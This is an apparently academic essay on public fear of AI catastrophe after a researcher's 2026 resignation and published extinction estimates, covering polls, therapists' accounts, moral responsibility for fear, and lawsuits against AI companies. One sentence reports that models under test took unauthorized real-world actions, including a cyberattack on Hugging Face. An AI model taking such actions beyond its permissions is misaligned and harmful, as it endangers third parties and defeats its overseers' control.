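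## Surveys and reports of fear about AI catastrophe

Researchers who asked schoolchildren about nuclear war had no unexposed group to compare them with. Researchers who study fear of artificial intelligence (AI) have the same problem, because a disaster that killed everyone would spare no town. They can, however, compare polls of Americans taken before and after the second week of September 2026, when millions of people learned that some of the people building AI see a real chance that it will kill everyone.

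### A resignation and a percentage

On Monday 7 September, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had left Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people and keeps making itself more capable. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

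Two people who still worked at Anthropic then backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

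Hubinger's figure is a catastrophe estimate, a published probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field often call such an estimate p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the reaction as an online panic and reports that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views. One person can view a post several times, and Hubinger gave his percentage in a separate post, so the count does not show how many people read his estimate.

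Similar numbers had been public for years. Axios and Nolan list several, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Who gave the estimate | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts | 5% | Human extinction or a similarly severe outcome |
| Typical researcher in the same survey, asked about losing control of advanced AI | 10% | The same outcomes, through loss of control |
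| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |

Hubinger's estimate is the only one here with a time limit. A sixty-year-old woman who hears an undated "10%" can suppose that it concerns her great-grandchildren, but not that Hubinger's does. The exact percentage may matter less than the time limit. If readers respond to written odds as Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants responded to the odds of an electric shock, an estimate of 1% would have alarmed them nearly as much.

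Axios points out that researchers may use an estimate of a 10% chance of AI catastrophe as shorthand for not knowing what an unprecedented technology will do. To the public, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety giving the same odds of catastrophe just before takeoff.

Other alarming news came out at about the same time. Nolan notes that models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had recently taken unauthorized actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei then published an essay urging American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Someone frightened in mid-September might have been reacting to Hubinger's percentage, but could equally have been reacting to the hacking or to the rival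 executives' shared call to slow down.

### Polls before and after the posts

Polls from before Coxon's post include one that YouGov ran in late February 2026 and one that the magazine The Argument ran around the beginning of June, which Jain (2026) presents in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The London firm Public First polled people online for Politico about a week after the post, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). YouGov was interviewing again a few days later for *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) appeared on 18 September and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September, so their interviews probably also took place after the post.

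| Poll | When | What the pollster asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2,177 adults | 18 February–1 March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat |
| Jain, 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico, 2,064 adults | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
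| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

In the winter, 41% of YouGov's respondents were concerned (the two parts add up to 40% because of rounding), compared with 73% of Quinnipiac's in September. The questions are too different to attribute the 32-point increase to Coxon and Hubinger. YouGov asked about a technology that "will cause the end of the human race". Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with because it asks only about a possible threat. Jain's 27% and Politico's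 63% are no easier to compare, because a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely.

Questions that pollsters repeat word for word are better evidence of change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with recent ones. The share concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The figures span three years, and YouGov had already found more Americans concerned than in March 2025, so the trend began long before Coxon resigned.

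The gap between liberals and conservatives suggests that politics shapes the answers. The Express Tribune notes that President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, and some of his supporters may say they are unconcerned partly for that reason. But party matters less among the people most convinced of catastrophe. Landymore reports that the 17% who told Politico's pollsters that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity were evenly split between Kamala Harris and Trump voters.

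In September, Quinnipiac repeated a question from March and found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from the March result. If the September warnings had made people generally more pessimistic about AI, this figure should have risen. It is weak evidence about fear of extinction, though, since someone can expect AI to help her in daily life now and to kill her years later.

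In Britain, YouGov published a question on 10 September, three days after Coxon's post, about whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". A person can answer "realistic" without being afraid. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed that week's warnings, does cover worry, but about AI's impact in general rather than extinction specifically.

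### What people mean by "concerned"

"Concerned" can describe a feeling, but it can also mean that extinction would be terrible, that it is fairly likely, or that the government should do something. If a pollster had asked the parents beside the shed how concerned they were about the explosives, they would have answered "very", and so would a fire inspector who had read the file but was not afraid.

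Quinnipiac's other results suggest that many people had policy in mind. In the same poll, 74% of adults called it very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Since 38% of all adults were very concerned about human survival, at least 8% were very concerned and still did not choose to stop. Some of them may have been terrified but thought a halt was impossible. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that "very concerned" generally meant "terrified".

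An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults makes it even harder to treat concern as suffering. In that poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned even more people. If concern meant distress, a large part of the country would have been distressed about several of these threats at once.

Headlines often present people's estimates of AI risk as feelings. Politico's pollsters asked about the size of the risk, and 63% of respondents called it moderate or worse. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported this as fear, and Landymore's headline described the majority as "terrified". Yet 26% of the same respondents thought AI leaders warn of extinction to make their products look powerful. Some of them may also have called the risk moderate.

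Jain's poll comes closer to showing how little some believers feel. It found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who expected extinction (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two. Jain's title takes this to mean that they don't care. Some may care a great deal but think politicians can do nothing about it, or they may give more weight to rent because it is due this month. They may also, like Loewenstein's dental patients, feel the dread only when the event is close.

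Pollsters have sometimes asked about feelings directly. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI. "Cautious" drew 54%, "concerned" 47% and "skeptical" 38%. A person can be cautious or sceptical without any unpleasant feeling. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* sorts voters' views of AI into categories, and 10% fall under "afraid or dangerous", down from 16% in 2023. Even that category mixes a feeling with a judgement, since a person may call AI dangerous without being afraid of it. The category shrank over a period when concern about extinction was rising among liberals, so the two questions seem to measure different things.

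The task group at Three Mile Island asked about symptoms, so it could estimate how many people the accident had severely demoralized. The percentage of adults who are concerned about AI can't be converted into such an estimate, because an unknown share of them have no symptoms.

### Jobs, money and other worries

People who are distressed about AI may be thinking of something other than extinction. Anthropic commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that job loss dominated their fears. Axios reports that Americans were already growing more negative about AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres before extinction became a common topic of conversation. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to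 harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents harming humanity on their own, which is the danger Coxon and Hubinger were mainly describing.

Worry about extinction and worry about jobs can move in opposite directions. Concern about AI ending the human race rose after March 2025, while YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell. A survey that measured only "AI anxiety" could have shown no change. Job worries are also less speculative for many people. A translator who has already lost half her clients would still be distressed if every researcher put the chance of extinction at zero.

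These worries are easy to confuse with one another. Thriveworks, a therapy company, says on its website that roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety. On 23 September, after that month's posts, the website of the Seattle television station KIRO 7 carried the company's article as *1 in 4 Americans are anxious about AI* (2026). A reader who had just heard about Hubinger's 10% could easily have mistaken the headline for a reaction to it.

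The survey behind the figure dates from March, six months before the posts. Thriveworks' *2026 Pulse on Mental Health Report* (2026) gives the share of respondents who named "increasing use of AI" as a cause of anxiety as 21%, closer to one in five. The company's article says this could include concerns about privacy, climate change and job security, as well as existential dread. Thriveworks sells treatment for anxiety, which gives it a financial incentive to round up.

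| Cause of anxiety, March 2026 | Share of 2,000 adults |
|---|---|
| Personal finances and cost of living | 48% |
| Political news and global events | 38% |
| Family and relationships | 34% |
| Workplace stress and job security | 29% |
| Increasing crime | 25% |
| Increasing use of AI | 21% |
| Contagious diseases | 18% |

Someone afraid of losing her job to a chatbot could have picked work, AI or both, and someone worried about extinction might have picked global events. The survey therefore does not show how many people were anxious about an AI catastrophe before or after September.

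These percentages also do not show that AI has increased people's total suffering. The share anxious about money fell from 54% in 2025 to 48% in the year AI joined the list. Kate Hanselman, who oversees psychiatry at Thriveworks, suggests that people worry less about their bank accounts when they are also worried about a geopolitical catastrophe. If worries displace one another in this way, some people who became anxious about AI may have been just as anxious about something else the year before. On the comparative account of harm, AI would then not have made them worse off.

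Americans were already becoming more anxious. In the American Psychiatric Association's *2026 Annual Mental Health Poll* (2026), which also predates the posts, 48% of respondents said they were more anxious than a year earlier, up from 43% in 2025. The association's chief executive blamed a combination of money, safety and rapid technological change. A researcher who found Americans more anxious in October than a year earlier would have to show that the increase exceeded this trend before attributing any of it to the posts.

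### What therapists hear

Therapists' accounts are a useful addition to polls because they describe people worried enough to talk about it in therapy. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), published a month after Coxon's post, describes therapists who are seeing more clients anxious about AI. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, including among clients who don't work in technology. She said she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls the feeling "techistential dread" and describes it as the vertigo of not knowing whether the next advance will help or hurt.

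These accounts are good evidence that some people suffer over AI but poor evidence of how many, because Thompson's clients live where the industry is and had already chosen to see a therapist. The accounts also don't make clear what the clients fear. Wilkes's vertigo is closer to anxiety than to dread, since it concerns a future that might turn out well, and a programmer who doesn't know whether she will have a profession in five years could feel it without thinking about extinction. Coleman expects the number of anxious clients to rise exponentially in the coming years, but a few therapists' impressions cannot support that forecast.

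People inside the AI companies may be suffering too. On the Sunday after his post, Coxon told the BBC that staff were frightened and that failing to slow down soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He knew his colleagues well, but he was trying to persuade the public that the companies should slow down. The staff heard the danger discussed every day, so their fear, if they are frightened, is weak evidence of how a person feels after reading one percentage on her phone.

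### What would show that estimates cause distress

An experimenter could separate the effect of a catastrophe estimate from the effect of the surrounding news by randomly assigning volunteers to read a report of Coxon's resignation that includes Hubinger's percentage, the same report without the percentage, or an article of equal length about something else. Extra distress in the first group compared with the second would be due to the percentage, and extra distress in the second compared with the third would be due to the news.

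The experimenter would have to measure symptoms, such as sleeplessness and unwanted thoughts, as well as concern. If the percentage raised concern but left symptoms unchanged, it would have changed people's opinions without making their lives feel worse. Distress that passes within hours is like the driver's moment of alarm when another car cuts in. The experimenter would have to keep measuring over the following weeks to find out whether an estimate affects people in anything like the way the crates affected the parents.

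Such an experiment would still probably understate the effect of hearing an estimate for the first time, because after a post with 110 million views, many volunteers in the second and third groups would already know the number. Similarly, everyone in the Alzheimer's trials already knew of a family risk.

Researchers could also study events they did not arrange. If a long-running health study questioned the same people about their sleep and mood in August and again in October, its staff could ask who had seen the posts and compare the changes. People who follow AI news closely may have been more anxious to begin with, so the August answers would be an essential baseline, as the mothers' earlier answers were in the study of the Three Mile Island restart. Analysing social media posts, as psychologists did after Hawaii's false missile alert, would be quicker but may work less well here, because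 the alert had a clear beginning and end while the news about AI kept coming.

Any of these studies would need to be large. Suppose that 15% of adults have severe symptoms of distress in ordinary times, as the task group estimated for the area around Three Mile Island, and that reading an estimate raises the share to 17%. Across all American adults, that rise would be more than five million people, but an experimenter would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Two polls of 2,000 adults, one before the posts and one after, would miss it more often than not, even if both pollsters asked about symptoms.

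## Whether publishing AI catastrophe estimates harms people

A school cook reads that Hubinger, a researcher at a leading AI company, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. She sleeps badly for a month. On most accounts of harm, the lost sleep harmed her whatever the true odds are, but it is not obvious who harmed her. Several companies built the systems she fears, Hubinger estimated the danger, and journalists and social media users spread his figure.

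### Builders, estimators and publishers

The case of the delivery driver who told the parents about the explosives is a smaller version of this puzzle. The parents would have slept if either he or the neighbour had been absent. The cook's case is harder because many other people could have frightened her instead. If Hubinger had kept quiet, the cook might have come across Hinton's figure a week later, in which case Hubinger did her little harm on the comparative account. On the causal account he still harmed her, because his figure kept her awake. The builders can make a similar excuse, since if one company shut down, the cook would still be afraid of its rivals, just as Nozick's villagers would still worry if one of the thirty firms took its lorry off the road.

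The people who spread the figure may have had the largest effect. Researchers had stated similar odds for years, but far more people saw such a figure in September, mainly because others repeated it, including critics who mocked it.

Someone can cause fear without being to blame for it. Bentham blamed the highway robber for the alarm his crime caused among travellers, although they learned of it from newspapers. This seems right, because the newspapers only reported what the robber had done, and he could expect people to hear of it. By the same reasoning, a company that builds something dangerous is responsible for the fear that an accurate report of the danger causes. It may have a good defence if the benefits justify the danger, but it can't shift the blame to whoever reported it.

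This reasoning depends on the danger being real. If there was no robbery, whoever made up the report is responsible for all the alarm.

### When the builder states the odds

Hubinger works for Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems. It is as if the neighbour had told the parents in the second week that the shed had a one in ten chance of blowing up, then gone home to stack more crates. His frankness has some value, because the parents can move the beds and he no longer has the power over them that comes from knowing about a danger they don't. But being told about the danger doesn't mean they have agreed to it. A shopper who reads the warning on a bottle of bleach can decide not to buy the bleach, but the cook can't avoid the risk of extinction by refusing to use Claude.

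Hubinger was giving his own opinion. Anthropic could have spared the cook her bad month by forbidding him to post it, but the danger would have been the same. If Anthropic had built nothing dangerous, it would have prevented both the danger and the fear.

A developer that publishes its estimate of the risk can also no longer claim to be unaware of it. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), sets out warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's 25% estimate. The plaintiffs then add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

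A company that tells staff to stop stating odds of catastrophe, to avoid being sued over the fear they cause, can still be sued for warning too little. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, asking a court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is a plaintiff's account of a Hawaii case that accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people adequately about known risks. To avoid both kinds of lawsuit, a company would have to make its systems safer, or be able to show that they already are, rather than just choose its words more carefully.

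### Despair

AI researchers Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and François Chollet, then at Google, have accused people who predict AI doom of harming their audience. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports LeCun's view that such predictions convince people that catastrophe is inevitable, so that they "get depressed and give up". He thinks fear can focus people's energy on finding solutions, but he objects to fear combined with helplessness. Chollet said he sometimes heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement.

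Both men were reacting to messages that a social media user had copied from the online chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. One person described "months of grief", another described six months of panic, and another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. Most polls about AI do not record symptoms like these. But a critic chose the messages to make a point, and PauseAI's members are probably among the people most worried about AI. Their joining a campaign also suggests that they had not given up.

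Chollet's correspondents lost money as well as peace of mind. Someone who stops saving $300 a month for ten years has $36,000 less at the end, before any growth. Hubinger's 10% estimate gives her little reason to stop, because it leaves a 90% chance that AI will not kill her in that time and that she may need the money. She has either taken "10%" to mean "certain" or believed someone like the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives as 99.99%. Anyone who publishes a 10% estimate could easily reduce this harm by printing the 90% beside it.

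Chollet also heard from people who had stopped saving because they expected AI to make everyone rich. Any objection to predictions of catastrophe based on lost savings therefore applies equally to predictions of widespread wealth.

An accurate estimate can also cause distress. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Some true information, such as a recipe for nerve gas, is hazardous because a criminal could use it. Other information does harm through the reactions of the people who learn it, as in the growth hormone cases. A catastrophe estimate is hazardous mainly in this second way, since a percentage does not help anyone build a weapon.

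Whether such a hazard is worth accepting depends partly on how people receive the information. The cook came across the figure while looking at pictures of her niece. Unlike the volunteers in the Alzheimer's trials, she had not asked for it and received no counselling. Journalists can't counsel every reader, but they could leave the percentage out of the headline so that people could decide whether to read on.

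### Fear as a sales pitch

Critics also suspect the companies of profiting from the alarm. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because it came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls companies' extinction warnings the "human extinction humble brag" and argues that investors who hear that AI could wipe out humanity conclude that it must be powerful, and therefore profitable. Rivalry adds to the pressure to make such statements, because if Altman said that OpenAI's models could end the human race and Amodei said nothing, OpenAI would seem to have the better models.

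An older version of the charge concerns politics. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, companies used talk of future risks to divert politicians from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

These arguments show why a company might tolerate alarming statements from its staff, but they explain less convincingly why the staff make them. Coxon gave up his job and accused his former employers of racing towards disaster, which is hard to explain as promotion. The plaintiffs in the November suit then used the companies' warnings to argue for halting the companies' most important work. They also quote a document that Anthropic filed that week for its share offering, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic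 AI incident. Companies usually list dangers in such documents so that investors who lose money can't complain that nobody told them, though a determined sceptic could read the warning as a boast.

An estimate of AI catastrophe can be accurate even if its publisher is proven to have a sales motive, just as a man who sells burglar alarms may be right about the number of burglars. The motive still matters, because frightening people to get something from them, such as money or votes, is a separate wrong. Terrorists do this by killing people, and a politician who plays up a threat to win an election does something similar without the violence. People who campaign for a halt to AI can do it too.

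It can be hard to tell a warning from this kind of manipulation, because both frighten people and both may be true. One test is whether the speaker corrects listeners who are more frightened than the evidence justifies, as someone trying to warn them would, or leaves them frightened because he benefits from it. A campaigner who meets a member too anxious to eat and tells the member only to recruit friends fails this test, even if the campaigner believes everything he has published.

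### The duty to warn

Most people think someone who knows of a serious danger to others should tell them, especially if he created it and they can't see it themselves. The delivery driver had good reason to speak up because the parents could protect the children. The cook can't protect anyone from a superintelligence so directly, but she can vote, write to her senator or join a campaign. She won't change much alone, but large numbers of voters can change the law. Axios reported in the week of the posts that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's dangers.

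The public also can't accept or refuse a risk without knowing that it exists. This argument is most persuasive for people whose governments can regulate the companies. A fisherman in Samoa may be just as frightened by the warning, but he has no vote in any country where the leading companies work, so for him the harm is greater relative to the benefit.

Suppressing the estimates would also make people apprehensive, as would Nozick's scheme of bribing victims to keep quiet. If AI companies forbade their staff to state the odds of catastrophe, and people knew about the ban, a week without alarming posts would not reassure them, and they might imagine odds higher than 10%.

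Nozick's reasoning applies only if people know that somebody is suppressing the news. A family that has never heard of the crates does not wonder why nobody mentions them. Most people were in roughly that position before September, and a perfectly kept secret would have spared them some anxiety. But AI companies could not keep such a secret, since one resignation brought the subject to millions of people. When a secret comes out, people are afraid and also have a reason to distrust anyone who tries to calm them, as happened after Chernobyl.

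### Guesses, exaggerations and careful estimates

All of this assumes that the published figure is informative. Hinton, who has given an estimate of his own, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios, in the article that quotes him, states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Hamiel complains about this in an AI Impacts survey, because being disempowered is very different from being dead.

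Even a guess can be useful, because it is worth knowing if people who have spent years on a problem can't say that a disaster is very unlikely. But a reader may assume that "10%" was calculated the way engineers calculate the chance that a bridge will fail, so estimators should say how they arrived at their numbers. Hamiel also wants anyone who predicts extinction to explain how it would happen, which would let readers judge the reasoning. He cites a report from RAND, an American research institute, whose researchers could not show in any scenario that AI could definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but could not rule it out. That conclusion supports calm about as well as alarm, though a careless headline could present it as a warning.

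Readers should also know how typical the estimator's views are. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named a threat to human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 5% named hype. This result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry most about misinformation. But it suggests that the profession as a whole is not preoccupied with extinction.

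Someone who exaggerates a risk is answerable for the extra fear this causes. If an honest report would have given a reader three bad nights and an inflated one gave her thirty, the person who inflated it owes her an explanation for the other twenty-seven. In practice the difference may be smaller, because the size of a written percentage may not affect fear much. Knowingly exaggerating is still lying, and it may do more damage by leading people to disbelieve the next warning.

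| The published figure | Who is answerable for the fear |
|---|---|
| Well founded and sincere | The builder, unless the benefits justify the danger |
| A sincere guess, described as a guess | The builder, as far as the danger is real |
| A sincere guess, presented as a measurement | The estimator and publisher for the extra fear, the builder for the rest |
| Knowingly exaggerated | The person who exaggerated for the extra fear, the builder for the rest |
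| Invented, about a harmless system | The inventor, for all of it |

The table is hard to apply because nobody knows how large the danger is, so nobody can say exactly how much of the cook's fear is extra. Builders and estimators will each tend to blame the other. A builder that claims an estimate is exaggerated should have to offer evidence about its own systems, since it knows them better than anyone else.

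### Paying for the fear

One of the three rules for risky acts makes the builder pay only those it injures. This rule fails completely for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company that expected to owe compensation only after the harm could treat extinction as costing it nothing beyond its own assets.

The builder could instead pay everyone it exposes to the risk, in advance. If the estimates frightened 2% of America's 265 million adults, or about 5.3 million people, for a month, and that distress were as bad as losing $200, the total harm would be equivalent to losing about $1 billion. The builder would struggle to identify the people who had been distressed, because anyone could claim to have been. Paying every adult $200 to make sure of reaching them would cost $53 billion, and 98% of the money would go to people who had not been distressed.

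That is less than 3% of the $2 trillion at which investors might value Anthropic. A very large company could perhaps afford what Nozick thought almost nobody could, so Rabinowitz's objection about the very rich applies more to AI companies than to a man who breaks arms.

No company could afford to pay for the danger itself. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, exposing 340 million Americans to a 10% chance of death is a loss of $340 trillion, or 170 times that $2 trillion. This is probably too low, because the $10 million figure comes from what people would pay to avoid tiny risks, and they would demand far more to accept a one in ten chance of dying. At $10 million per death, the $1 billion of fear exceeds the expected loss from the danger only if the true chance of extinction is below about one in three million.

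### Restricting the development or the speech

Based on the arithmetic, fear seems to add little to the case for restricting AI development if the danger is anywhere near the published estimates. Anyone who believes the 10% estimate already has a much stronger reason, which is the danger itself. Fear matters more when people can't agree about the odds, since they can still agree that some people are losing sleep. But if fear were the only reason for a halt, the companies could respond by reassuring people, just as the neighbour could have given the parents a sedative.

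Nozick's argument fits extinction well in one way, because nobody could honestly promise to compensate people for it, but it fits badly in others. Killing everyone would cross every boundary, but training a model only might lead to that, and Rothbard's objection is strongest on this point. Many people fear nuclear power and some fear vaccines, so a legislator who wanted to single out AI would need evidence of the danger, which the fear would only supplement.

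A halt might not end the fear either. If a court stopped the five companies in the November suit, developers in China could continue, and the cook might be as worried as before.

The argument gives almost no support for restricting publication. An honest estimate may leave the cook worse off, but in Nozick's terms publishing it does not cross her boundary, so there are no grounds for prohibiting it. A ban would also leave the danger in place and make people suspicious of silence. Fraud is different, because even Nozick's minimal state protects people from it. If a company knowingly published false odds to raise its share price, the state could punish it for deceiving its investors, even if the odds frightened nobody.

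Builders, estimators and journalists can still have moral duties that no law should enforce. For example, a newspaper treats its readers badly if it runs the headline "AI will kill us all within ten years" over a story about a guess that the risk is 10%, but no court should punish it.

### The November suit

Fear seems to play no part in the plaintiffs' legal case. They call the odds "terrifying" in their complaint, but they use them as evidence that the danger is real and that the companies know it. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, does not list distress among the alleged injuries. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems, and that the plaintiffs say the threat has forced them to divert resources from their other work.

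The groups are suing under a California law that limits who may bring a case. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17204* (Public.Law), public officials can sue on the public's behalf, but a private person must have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property". A month of bad nights does not meet that requirement, but money an organization spends to counter an unfair practice can, as Justice Evans wrote for the Supreme Court of California in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*. The groups' diverted resources therefore matter a great deal to their right to sue, although the loss is trivial compared with human extinction.

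The plaintiffs also rely on public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains as harm to public health and enjoyment. This resembles Nozick's public wrong, because the harm falls on the community as well as on particular victims. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs point to past incidents and the potential for future harm, though a lawyer could try to argue that widespread fear spoils people's enjoyment of their lives.

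In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports that the nonprofits are seeking a ban rather than damages. They want the court to forbid any system more capable than the companies' best on the day of filing, and to forbid AI from conducting research on its own to develop more capable AI. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks so broad an order will be much harder to justify.

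The cook's fear alone would not have qualified her to join them. If she had paid a therapist $150, she could have pointed to lost money, but she would still have had to show that she lost it because of the companies' unfair business practices. Their lawyers would surely have replied that she lost it because of Hubinger's post.

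## Whether people can be blamed for reacting with fear

The companies' lawyers might also have told the cook that her bad month was her own fault, because she should not have let a percentage frighten her. People often say this about other people's fears, and they can mean several things. They may mean that her fear is unfitting, because AI is not dangerous, or not dangerous enough to warrant so much fear. They may mean that it is imprudent, because she loses sleep over it and gains nothing. If they add that she can't help it, they are usually defending her. They are saying that she deserves reproach only if they mean that she is blameworthy.

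A fear can be unfitting, imprudent or blameworthy without being all three. The family beside sandbags labelled "dynamite" has an unfitting fear but has done nothing to deserve blame. A passenger on a plane whose engines have failed has a fitting fear that does him no good. A man's phobia of moths may be unfitting and imprudent, but it may also be very hard to control, and his friends would think it cruel to blame him for it.

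### Fear that fits and fear that helps

Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, discusses an influential argument by the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson (2000). They hold that an emotion fits if it represents its object accurately, much as a true belief does, so fear fits only what is really fearsome. They accuse many moral philosophers of "the moralistic fallacy", inferring that an emotion doesn't fit from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it. For example, a widow's grief may harm her children, and perhaps she should restrain it for their sake, but it still fits because her husband's death is sad.

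People can make the same mistake about usefulness. Telling the cook that worrying won't help gives her a reason to worry less, but no reason to think that AI is safe. Likewise, predictions of doom could be accurate even if, as LeCun complains, they make people depressed.

A fear can also be reasonable without being fitting. The family's fear did not fit, because the sand was harmless, but the label gave them good reason to be afraid. Nobody knows how dangerous AI is, so nobody can say with confidence whether the cook's fear fits. Her critics can only ask whether she had good reason for it.

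Whether fear is useful depends on what the person still has to decide. Kurth imagines a man whose mother has Alzheimer's and has always been terrified of nursing homes. His doctor suggests moving her into one. Anxiety makes him look for alternatives, and Kurth thinks that feeling none would be a failing, because it would show detachment from what was at stake. D'Arms and Jacobson, quoted by Yao, describe a brave warrior facing a battle he must not lose. The danger is real, so fear would be fitting, but they think it best that he feels none, because fear would not help him act well. According to a review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, they hold more generally that virtuous people will not fear everything fearsome.

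The son still has a choice to make, unlike the warrior, who has made his. The cook is in the son's position for a week or two, while she decides whether to write to her senator or change her plans. After that, her anxiety is of little use. An AI executive who puts the odds of disaster at 25% has new decisions to make every week, so by Kurth's reasoning a lack of anxiety would be more worrying in the executive than in the cook.

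### Blame for feelings nobody chose

One argument holds that nobody can be blamed for fear, because people are to blame only for what they do voluntarily and nobody feels fear voluntarily. In *Involuntary Sins*, Adams (1985) accepts that emotions are involuntary but denies that people can be blamed only for what is voluntary. He says an act is within a person's control when she would do it right away if and only if she fully tried. Standing up usually meets this condition, but calming down does not.

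Adams's main example is ingratitude. A man hates depending on anyone, and so comes to resent a woman who has made sacrifices for him. He never chose to resent her, and he could not have fought the feeling before he noticed it. Adams thinks the man is to blame anyway, because the resentment is itself a fault, whether or not an earlier choice led to it.

The philosopher Alan Donagan holds that people are to blame for ignorance only if they failed to take due care. He suggests that an officer raised in the Hitler Youth might therefore not be to blame for failing to understand his duty to noncombatants. Adams replies that the officer's beliefs are part of who he is morally, and that his upbringing is a reason to show him mercy but does not free him from blame.

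Other philosophers who reject the requirement of voluntary control say that people are answerable for attitudes that reflect their judgments. It makes sense to ask a man why a small slight made him so angry, and to expect a reason or an apology, but not to ask him to justify being hard of hearing. Fear often reflects a judgment that something is dangerous, so on this view people are often answerable for it. But some fears outlast the judgment. A man who is convinced that flying is safe may still shake at take-off, and because his shaking doesn't reflect his judgment, it is more like poor hearing than like anger.

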